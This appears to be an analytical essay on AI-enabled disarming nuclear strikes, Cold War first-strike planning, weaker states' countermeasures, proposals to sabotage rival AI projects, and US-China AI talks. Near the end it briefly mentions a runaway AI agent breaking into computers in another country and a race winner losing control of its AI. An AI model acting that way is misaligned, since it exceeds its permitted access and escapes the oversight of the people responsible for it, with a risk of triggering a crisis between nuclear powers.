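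An official who called a first strike "99 per cent effective" could mean a 99 per cent chance of preventing all retaliation or a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. Against a large arsenal, the second could leave a much lower chance of preventing all retaliation.

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, six survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.2 per cent. If a missile defence then stops 90 per cent of the survivors, each of the original warheads has a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving. The chance that none arrives is 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent with the same defence, the strike would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, and to raise it to 99 per cent, a 99.98 per cent chance.

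American planners set a similar standard in 1960, when they drew up SIOP-62, the country's first unified nuclear war plan. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites the historian David Rosenberg's evidence that they sought up to 97 per cent assurance of destroying the first 200 aim points. If the 97 per cent applied to each point separately, they would have missed six on average and had a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying all 200, almost the same results as in the example of 600 warheads.

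The attacker would face a 45 per cent chance that at least one warhead arrives, but the average number arriving is only 0.6. If losing a city does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 30 units, a tenth of what lasting dominance was worth, so a leader who went by averages would attack. Under Tan's rule, the leader would attack only if the gain were more than 800 units, because every failure is counted as doing the full 1,000 units of harm. That overstates the harm here, since most failures would let through only one or two warheads. But if a leader thinks, as Bundy did, that losing even one city is a catastrophe, the average is a poor guide.

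### Why failures come in groups

The figure of 55 per cent holds only if each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. But one submarine carries many warheads, and Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that it could be as many as 200. A single planning mistake could also spare weapons all over the country. In the second row of the table, the rival keeps its 600 warheads in 50 groups of 12, and the attacker destroys or misses each group as a whole. In the third row, the warheads are separate again, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a mistake by the attacker lets half the arsenal survive.

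| How the strike can fail | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets past a 90% defence | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead separately | 6 | 0.2% | 55% | 0.6 |
| In groups of 12 | 6 | 60% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Separately, with a 5% chance of a shared mistake | 21 | 0.2% | 52% | 2.1 |

Grouping warheads makes an attacker far more likely to destroy all of them, although the average number that survive stays the same. If the attack misses any, at least a dozen survive. A state that puts its weapons on a few submarines therefore depends on those submarines staying hidden, but it can be almost sure that some weapons will survive if it spreads the same number across hundreds of trucks.

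The shared mistake lowers the chance that no warheads arrive by only three percentage points, so a leader who looked only at that number might hardly notice it. But if the mistake occurred, about 30 warheads would get past the defence, and this possibility accounts for nearly three-quarters of the damage the attacker should expect. Better weapons would not remove the risk, because even if the strike worked perfectly whenever its assumptions were correct, its chance of success could not exceed 95 per cent, and the prize would have to be at least *D*/19.

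Many things could cause such a mistake. Software trained on one kind of missile truck might fail to detect every truck of another kind. All the attacker's missiles of one class might share a faulty part. The US Navy had this problem in the Second World War, when its torpedoes kept failing to explode.

### The American monopoly and talk of preventive war

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with them, so by Tan's rule an attack was worthwhile if the prize outweighed the attacker's other losses. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it before it built up an arsenal.

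The other drawbacks of an attack were very serious. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and only about 50 two years later. In May 1949, a secret military review, the Harmon report, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It concluded that the attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from taking much of Western Europe.

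Air force commanders were still discussing the same problem after the monopoly ended. Burr (2007) published records of their conference in Puerto Rico in April 1950, where they went over a plan to bomb 123 Soviet cities in an offensive lasting several months. Most of the bombers would have flown from British bases. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, asked what good it would do to destroy Russian industry if the Soviet army overran Europe. The commanders were especially worried that they didn't know where the Soviet nuclear sites were, which meant they couldn't hit the bombs before the Soviets could use them.

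Some air force generals wanted to attack anyway. General George Kenney wrote to Vandenberg that the United States should "take the offensive as soon as possible", and that nobody could call this preventive war because a state of war already existed. A few months later, General Orvil Anderson boasted publicly that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", although the air force had just admitted it couldn't locate those targets. The air force removed him from his post. In September 1950, President Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

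### Kaysen's plan of 1961

By 1961 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union, while few Soviet weapons could reach the United States. Kaysen (1961) set out his plan for a small first strike in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. The government has since released the memorandum with many passages missing. Kaysen wanted the option in case the Soviet army defeated American troops in Europe and Kennedy decided to start a nuclear war.

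SIOP-62, the only existing US plan for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, would have used up to 3,423 weapons and killed 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Kaysen wrote that the attack was so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming, making retaliation inevitable.

His own plan had 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases where bombers would stop on their way to the United States, and 16 points at missile sites. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. He assumed that 21 of these were close enough to others for one aircraft to bomb both, so 41 bombers would be enough. He added 14 for losses on the way. All 41 had to reach their first targets within 15 minutes of one another.

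The attack would have killed perhaps 500,000 to one million Soviet citizens. Kaysen's estimates of American deaths covered a much wider range, because anywhere from none to almost all of the Soviet force could survive. Even a few megatons aimed at cities could kill 5 to 13 million Americans, because New York and Chicago held so many people. Kaysen hoped to discourage retaliation by sparing Soviet cities and keeping a large reserve to threaten them. He wrote that whether this would work "remains a matter of speculation".

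The plan depended on several assumptions, and any one of them could have ruined it:

- Soviet bombers would be on the ground at bases the Americans knew about.
- The Soviet Union had no more than eight intercontinental missile sites.
- No Soviet missile submarine would be in a position to fire.
- Low-flying bombers would get past Soviet radar without setting off an alarm.
- Soviet missile crews would take longer to launch than the bombers took to reach them.

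If each of these five had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 59 per cent. Kaysen knew that much of this was guesswork. He called his allowance for lost bombers "quite arbitrary" and said that only detailed studies and exercises could show whether the raid would work. He still thought the raid had a fair chance of substantial success.

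According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Taylor gave Kennedy a summary on 19 September and sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day, General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, told Kennedy he doubted the latest estimate of only about 20 Soviet launch pads. He wanted to resume spy flights over the Soviet Union and to strike first if nuclear war became inevitable. The flights might have found more targets, but they might also have put Soviet forces on alert before an attack.

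Kennedy asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles. The answer, a week later, was up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby and the missiles had no fuel, but only five to ten minutes if everything was ready. This was a serious problem for Kaysen's plan, because he intended it for use after a battle in Europe, when Soviet crews would probably be on alert. A surprise attack in peacetime would have had a better chance of catching the missiles on the ground, but Kennedy would have had far less reason to order it.

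The plan also repelled some people who heard about it. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, which draws on interviews with Kaysen and other officials, Fred Kaplan reports that Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen called Kaysen crazy. In his October reply, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 and did not take up the limited strike, so Kennedy never had a finished version he could order. Six days after Lemnitzer's reply, Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement over Berlin.

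### The missiles in Cuba

A year later, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing them. This would have been a small disarming strike with conventional weapons. The targets were about 150 km from Florida, and American aircraft were photographing them every day.

Even so, the generals couldn't promise to destroy all the missiles. McNamara's notes of a meeting on 21 October 1962 record Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saying that the best they could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. According to the notes, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of those on the island. On those figures, the attack would have destroyed at most 54 per cent of the missiles there. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

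The Americans were also wrong about things that nobody at the meeting could have included in a calculation. They thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. They had not located the nuclear warheads, and they did not know that the Soviet force had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that it could have used against an invasion. Many of Kennedy's advisers expected an invasion to follow the bombing. American officials learned the full extent of this only about 30 years later.

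During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had several thousand warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, against perhaps 300 that could reach the United States. In 1982, six of Kennedy's former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote in *Time* that this superiority had not been a critical factor, because nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides. By then some of them were arguing publicly against new nuclear weapons, so their memories may have been selective. But Shapley reports that McNamara also privately judged during the crisis that a single warhead on an American city would be too many.

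Officials also raised moral objections. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet the same officials kept preparing to bomb and invade Cuba if the blockade failed. Their doubts made them try the blockade first, but we don't know whether they would have lasted if the missiles had stayed.

### The finding of 1963

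A secret group called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee calculated each year how a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would turn out. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes its reports from 1957 to 1963. In the 1962 report, the group imagined two wars in 1965 that grew out of fighting in Vietnam. The Soviet Union struck first in one and the United States in the other. Both wars killed millions of people in each country, but the group concluded that the balance afterwards would favour the United States.

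A year later the group found no such advantage. It studied hypothetical wars between 1964 and 1968 and concluded that neither country could avoid "very severe damage and high casualties", even if the United States struck first. General Leon Johnson, the group's director, presented the findings on 12 September 1963 and told Kennedy that unacceptable damage was unavoidable in a nuclear war. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and said, in the record Burr quotes, "Preemption was not possible for us."

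Johnson thought a nuclear war was impossible if rational men were in charge, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that if each side thought the other would never use nuclear weapons, one might push the other too far. The war plan also kept its option for a pre-emptive strike. Kennedy's conclusion therefore didn't rule out a first strike, although it made one look like a way to limit a disaster that was already coming.

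Both reports covered 1965 and came from the same group, so the change within a year is a reason to distrust such forecasts. *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994), an article in *The American Prospect*, claims that some air force and CIA leaders expected in 1961 to have enough missiles for a successful first strike by late 1963. The National Security Archive disputes this, replying that the 1961 briefing in question described a Soviet surprise attack, not a plan for an American one. If some leaders did expect a chance to strike first, Johnson told Kennedy the opposite in his briefing, just when that chance was supposed to come.

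### Two explanations for American restraint

The hopeful explanation for American restraint is that a small risk of losing cities, together with moral limits, is enough to restrain even a leader who is far ahead. If so, a state with a large AI advantage would probably hold back too. The other explanation is that the United States never had a first strike that could have decided a war without unacceptable consequences, so its presidents gave up very little by not attacking. In that case, we can learn little from this history about what a president would do with a strike that was likely to work.

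The weakness of the early US nuclear arsenal explains well why the United States didn't attack its rivals during its nuclear monopoly. But that period can't show that fear of nuclear retaliation restrains leaders, because no other country had nuclear weapons.

This explanation works less well for 1961. SIOP-62 had more than 3,000 weapons, and the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles. But the Americans lacked reliable knowledge of where every Soviet weapon was and how fast it could launch. AI might help to solve these problems. A 1960 Pentagon study, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises, concluded that neither superpower could neutralise the other's retaliatory force "without a major technological breakthrough". The study thus allowed for the kind of breakthrough that people now expect from AI.

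Moral limits had some effect, as the reactions of Truman, Sorensen and Robert Kennedy show, but they seem to apply mainly to nuclear weapons and mass killing. States have attacked nuclear programmes with conventional weapons before the target had a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If an AI advantage let a state disarm a nuclear rival with conventional missiles and drones, its leaders might feel much less moral reluctance, though they would still have to fear retaliation.

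Officials have sometimes held back from attacking a country without nuclear weapons for practical rather than moral reasons. In April 1964, six months before China's first nuclear test, the State Department planner Robert Johnson examined whether to attack China's nuclear facilities. Burr says Johnson saw grave risks in every kind of surprise attack, including drawing in the Soviet Union. Johnson thought even a covert raid might lead China to attack Taiwan. The United States was vastly stronger than China, but the risks still outweighed what it would have gained.

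These cases support a limited version of the hopeful explanation. American leaders did not gamble on a doubtful first strike when they had another way out, and they always had one. The Berlin crisis ended with a wall, and the Cuban crisis with a deal in which both sides removed missiles. No adviser seems ever to have offered an American president a strike that was very likely to prevent all retaliation at a time when waiting looked disastrous. A leader with a large AI advantage could be the first to get such an offer.

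### Whether a leader would trust an AI's estimate

The offer might come with an AI's estimate of the odds. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's claim to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Her doubt is reasonable because nobody could check before an attack that the AI hadn't missed any.

A tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts. An armed force could run that many trials on parts of the problem, but it couldn't test the whole attack even once. Even if the smaller tests succeeded, the attacker wouldn't know whether the rival had an undetected submarine, or had secretly ordered its forces to fire if they lost contact with the capital.

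A leader should count doubts about the AI as part of the risk. Suppose the AI estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the real chance is 50 per cent if its reasoning is flawed. The table shows how the answer changes with the leader's trust in the AI, again with *D* at 1,000 units and no cost of attacking.

| Leader's confidence that the AI is right | Overall chance of success | Smallest prize | The same in units |
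|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | *D*/99 | 10 |
| 95% | 97% | *D*/28 | 36 |
| 80% | 89% | about *D*/8 | 121 |
| 50% | 75% | about *D*/3 | 342 |

A leader who was 80 per cent confident in the AI would need a prize 12 times larger than one who trusted it completely. Raising the AI's estimate of success from 99 to 99.99 per cent would hardly help, because this leader's overall chance of success would still be only 90 per cent. However, lasting dominance, valued at 300 units, would justify the attack in every row except the last, so a leader wouldn't have to trust the AI completely to act on its advice.

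Leaders have also trusted confident estimates that turned out to be wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded five months later, and inspectors found no stockpiles. The mistake did great harm, but Iraq could not destroy American cities. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has more to fear from the opposite error, overlooking weapons that exist, as the Americans did in Cuba. A president considering such an attack would have much stronger reasons to question an intelligence estimate than in 2002, although one who already wanted to attack might question it less.

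An AI could earn some trust by making many predictions that people could check, such as where a rival's ships would be next week or when the rival would test a missile. A government could also ask several AI systems to look for flaws in the plan. If those systems had learned from the same data, they could all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the plan was sound. The rival might also have planted false data. Asking people to review the plan would help, but if the AI's reasoning was too complicated for them to follow, they could only check its inputs and its past record.

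Kaysen's criticism of SIOP-62 also applies to AI estimates. The planners had calculated an average 87 per cent chance that at least one weapon would explode at a given aim point. Kaysen pointed out that the figures behind such results were highly uncertain and left out the possibility that a Soviet attack would destroy American bases first. An AI could calculate the chance to more decimal places without having any better figures to work from. If it reported its own uncertainty honestly, it might give a lower chance of success than human planners would, and make a leader less willing to attack.

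## Whether the weaker state could adapt in time

A disarming strike that would work this year might fail next year if the weaker state has changed its forces. To be safe, the weaker state has to restore its retaliatory force before the leader is ready to attack, but it doesn't have to catch up in AI.

Suppose the leader takes *F* years to field a new weapon or sensor. The rival notices the work *N* years after it starts, and then takes *R* years to counter it. The window of vulnerability lasts

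*N* + *R* − *F*

years, and if the result is zero or less, no window opens. The values in the table are invented, though some of the building times are close to Pimpale's estimates.

| What the leader develops | Years to field (*F*) | Years before the rival notices (*N*) | The rival's response | Years to respond (*R*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 4 | 1 | Design faster-burning missiles | 5 | 2 years |
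| Interceptors in orbit | 4 | 1 | Put more warheads on existing missiles | 1 | None |
| 10,000 drones to hunt submarines | 3 | 1 | Build a new class of submarine | 6 | 4 years |
| 10,000 drones to hunt submarines | 3 | 1 | Lay mines and decoys around patrol areas | 1 | None |
| Software that finds missile trucks in stored satellite images | 0.5 | 2 | Net the roads and change routes | 0.25 | 1.75 years |

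A country can't hide a build-up of satellites or interceptors for long, so its rival gets years of warning and can begin several responses at once, in case some fail.

If the leader gets better at analyzing data it already has, the rival may get no warning at all. For example, if a missile truck appears occasionally in ten years of radar images, the leader might use a new AI model to find patterns in its movements without launching another satellite. It could then attack with missiles it already owns. In the last row of the table, the rival needs only three months to protect its trucks, but goes two years without knowing that it should. A cautious government can avoid this delay by covering its roads with nets before it has any evidence of a threat. Netting is cheap enough to make this sensible, but few states could afford to replace their submarines on a suspicion.

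### How fast AI and weapons programmes move

AI is improving much faster than armed forces buy weapons. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Even at the slower rate, task length would grow sevenfold in a year. But these are mostly software tasks, and a model can check its code in seconds, while a navy may need months to test a new sensor at sea.

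The effect on research as a whole is smaller. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In the 2025 essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, writes in the same collection that he doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he allows more than a few years after that for armies and economies to absorb it. The median expert forecast in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute was 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives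 this century. A state that planned for 2050 could lose its deterrent long before then, but planning for 2027 might mean spending heavily on countermeasures before they were needed.

Even a brilliant weapon designed by AI would need factories to build it and armed forces that had learned to use it. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefit may therefore go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. He thinks a state's success at this depends more on how well its government and society settle competing interests than on the AI.

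How quickly a state can build new nuclear forces depends greatly on urgency. The United States began its Polaris submarine missile programme at the end of 1956, and the first boat went on patrol in November 1960. It began developing the Columbia-class submarine in 2011 and doesn't expect the first patrol until about 2030. A state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might work at the Polaris pace. China dug its three new silo fields in about three years, although most of the silos still seem to be empty.

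A lead in AI also has to last long enough to become a lead in weapons. Pimpale estimates that the United States is currently seven months ahead of China. If China stayed that far behind at each stage, and its countermeasures took as long to build as the American weapons, the American advantage would last only about seven months. An advantage of several years would require a much longer lead in AI or an American arms industry much faster than China's.

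### More warheads and stranger hiding places

Building more of the same weapons is a slow way to restore a retaliatory force. China has added about 400 warheads since 2020, or roughly 80 a year. If better American weapons cut the share that would survive a strike from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, China would need ten times as many warheads, or 6,200, for the same number to survive. Reaching that total at the current rate would take about 70 years. Raising the surviving share back to 10 per cent would have the same effect without any new warheads.

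Russia could expand faster because it keeps more than half of its stockpile in storage. Many of those warheads are for short-range weapons, but Russia could load others onto its long-range missiles, and New START no longer limits how many. However, a silo missile with ten warheads is a better target than one with a single warhead, since an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads. Other states also can't tell from the extra warheads whether their owner means to retaliate or to strike first.

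Fearon lists more unusual options, such as hiding nuclear weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits, but the United States, Russia and China have all joined treaties that forbid both. He also mentions Andrew Lim's suggestion that these countries could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of foreign navies. Baikal might be suitable because it is more than 1,600 metres deep, but Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, which would barely cover a missile submarine. Each country would also need to build a shipyard on the shore, and satellites could watch the construction.

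Russia's response to American missile defence shows how long new weapons can take to develop. In December 2001, President Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972. In March 2018, President Putin told parliament that weapons including Poseidon and Sarmat were Russia's response. He announced a successful test of Poseidon more than seven years later. Russia had time because American defences remained far too small to stop its arsenal. It may feel less secure about Golden Dome, which Russia and China called "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025.

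### Higher alert and launch on warning

A state can raise its alert level in hours or days. In the earlier example of an attack on China, going on alert raised the average number of surviving missiles from 20 to 48. But submarines need repairs and crews need rest, so a state can't keep most of its force dispersed for years. Its rival might also mistake missile trucks leaving their garrisons for preparations to attack, and put its own forces on alert.

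Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles without requiring new ones, and both Russia and China have described it in writing. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against its territory as one condition for using nuclear weapons. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by China's Academy of Military Science, says China could fire back after confirming an enemy nuclear launch but before the missiles land. The book treats this as consistent with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

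The policy works only against attacks that sensors detect in time. It wouldn't help against small drones that reached a silo unnoticed or malware that disabled the launch equipment, and a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive before the state could respond. So the quickest response offers little protection against some of the threats AI is most likely to create.

It also makes false alarms much more dangerous. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message didn't reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Their warning reached President Yeltsin before the Russians saw that the rocket was heading away from them.

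Suppose a country has one alarm this serious every ten years and would wrongly launch in 2 per cent of such cases. Its chance of starting a war by mistake within 50 years is about 10 per cent. If it adopted a faster procedure that made it launch wrongly in 10 per cent of cases, that chance would be 41 per cent.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

The weaker state could instead try to stop the lead from growing. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would be deterred from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

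Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A rival would start with espionage, then secretly sabotage the training of an AI model, for example by bribing an insider to tamper with the data. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think this situation already exists, because AI projects are so exposed. They estimate that a data centre buried for protection could take three to five times as long to build, and the rival could sabotage it during construction.

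MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Under mutual assured destruction, a state whose submarines will survive an attack can wait and retaliate afterward. A state relying on MAIM has to act before anyone has attacked it, on evidence that a rival's research is becoming dangerous, and its threat is useless if it waits too long. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

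Mazarr, a RAND researcher, also doubts that anyone could carry out the threat. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, and a state that reached superintelligence early enough might be able to block the attack. Cyberattacks would be easier to launch than air strikes, but a state far ahead in AI would probably also be better at defending its computers. The weaker state could then be left with only the most dangerous options, such as China firing an intercontinental missile at a data centre in Texas, which would look like a nuclear attack until the missile landed.

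AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that either country could miss a real breakthrough or mistakenly sabotage a harmless project. Mistaken sabotage could be very common. If five of 100 large AI projects were dangerous, and intelligence agencies correctly identified 90 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, they would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones. If a country attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

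Hendrycks and colleagues offer remedies for some of these problems. States could build data centres far from cities, agree on what each kind of attack would mean, and let inspectors confirm that a facility is running only ordinary services. The inspectors could be AI systems that report whether the site complies without revealing its secrets. These measures would help, but a state willing to admit inspectors could probably agree to limits without the threat of sabotage.

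Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would carry out serious sabotage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, delays American AI by at least six months. Six months is short compared with a submarine programme, but it would remove most of a seven-month lead.

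### Why deterrence could become unstable before it fails

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war before any state is able to carry one out. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will matter more than how close it really is.

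In the earlier example, the weaker state valued its allies, disputed territories and trade routes at 500 units, and all-out war would do it 1,000 units of harm. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance that the leader will soon be able to disarm it and take everything. Its expected loss from waiting is 200 units. If sabotage had an even chance of preventing this, it would reduce the expected loss by 100 units, which would justify up to a 10 per cent risk of all-out war. If the state saw only a 4 per cent chance of being disarmed, sabotage would justify up to a 1 per cent risk. An exaggerated intelligence report could therefore lead the state to accept the higher risk, even if the leader could not disarm it.

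The leading state would also have reasons to hurry. If its rival will have new submarines in three years, it has to use its advantage before then or lose it. If it expects sabotage, it may want to destroy the rival's missiles and cyber units before they can reach its data centres. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because so much could go wrong and few goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Such a crisis is the more plausible danger, because fear of an attack makes leaders accept worse odds.

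The phrase "window of vulnerability" became popular in the late 1970s, when Paul Nitze and other critics of arms control warned that accurate new Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos. President Carter planned to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. Two years later, a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, concluded that the silos' vulnerability was less alarming than it seemed, because submarines and bombers would make it very difficult to attack the whole force successfully. The supposed window lasted for years, and the Soviet Union never tried to use it. A large AI advantage would be more worrying if it threatened silos, truck-mounted missiles and submarines in the same few years.

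Germany before the First World War is a less reassuring case. In 1905 Russia was losing a war against Japan and facing a revolution at home, but Germany did not attack. In 1914 Russia was recovering quickly, and German generals feared that its army would be too strong to beat by about 1917. This fear helped persuade the government to risk a war, though historians disagree about how much. The prospect of losing their advantage seems to have influenced German leaders more than the advantage itself.

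RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how to respond if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on how much the first country to reach AGI would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Real officials would also have to guess how large that gain would be.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and governments careless. Openness helps the weaker state notice a threat to its nuclear deterrent sooner, but faster progress gives it less time to respond.

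China does not seem close to panic. Mazarr says that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, experts there see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This makes an early Chinese attack less likely, but it could also leave China slow to notice if progress suddenly sped up.

### Riding out the race or calling it off

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, whichever country gets ahead. The strategy doesn't try to win the AI race or slow it down. Such preparations would also suit a weaker state. If it has already designed and tested countermeasures, it can field them soon after a threat appears, which reduces *R* in the earlier formula. A poorer state could not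 prepare for everything, so it would have to guess which threat would come first.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies on resilience. He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, and better intelligence about each other's progress. His case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven steps. A sudden leap would severely strain the promises just when both countries needed them.

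In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but point out that rivals who believed this would have good reason to attack the project. A state could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the argument for racing, which assumes that states know what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman also think that a project that large would be almost impossible to hide, and that no state could be sure of winning a close race.

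Even the winner of an AI race might lose control of its AI, or a few people in its own country might use it to take power. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Whether a state should race depends partly on how much it values racing alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 100, a race between both at 20, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it values racing alone at 80, because winning would be dangerous, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it values racing alone at 120, it should race however much it trusts its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* is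 therefore persuasive to a government that fears its own superintelligence, but much less so to one confident of controlling it.

### Treaties and the American-Chinese dialogue

A treaty could end the weaker state's period of vulnerability without anyone building a weapon. The ABM Treaty did something like this by banning nationwide missile defences and interceptors in space. A similar ban would suit Golden Dome, because other countries could check compliance by counting satellites. It would have to come early, because the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate the ABM Treaty, and a government that has already paid for thousands of interceptors may not want to give them up.

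Limits on AI would be much harder to check. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

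Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The two views are partly compatible, since inspectors might notice a very large new data centre but miss an existing model adapted to search satellite images for missile trucks. A treaty could therefore slow the growth of a lead without preventing the threats to a retaliatory force that are hardest to detect.

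States could also make promises about how they treat each other's deterrents. In a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a nuclear first strike and to prioritize weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists use the term "asymmetric strategic stability" for a balance in which unequal powers remain vulnerable to each other. An American commitment to preserve that balance would reassure China, but Delaney doubts that a promise made before the United States gained overwhelming superiority could bind it afterwards.

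The United States and China have made only modest agreements so far. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Both planned another exchange for November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the countries were setting up the channel and expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

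The AI incident channel that the US and China plan to set up is for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

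A quick explanation could stop a frightened government from treating a runaway AI agent as the start of a disarming strike. But that government would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a real attacker could send the same message to gain a few minutes. Neither announcement limits interceptors, submarine tracking or attacks on AI programmes. If the United States or China began to fear for its retaliatory force, it would still have to rely mainly on its own preparations.
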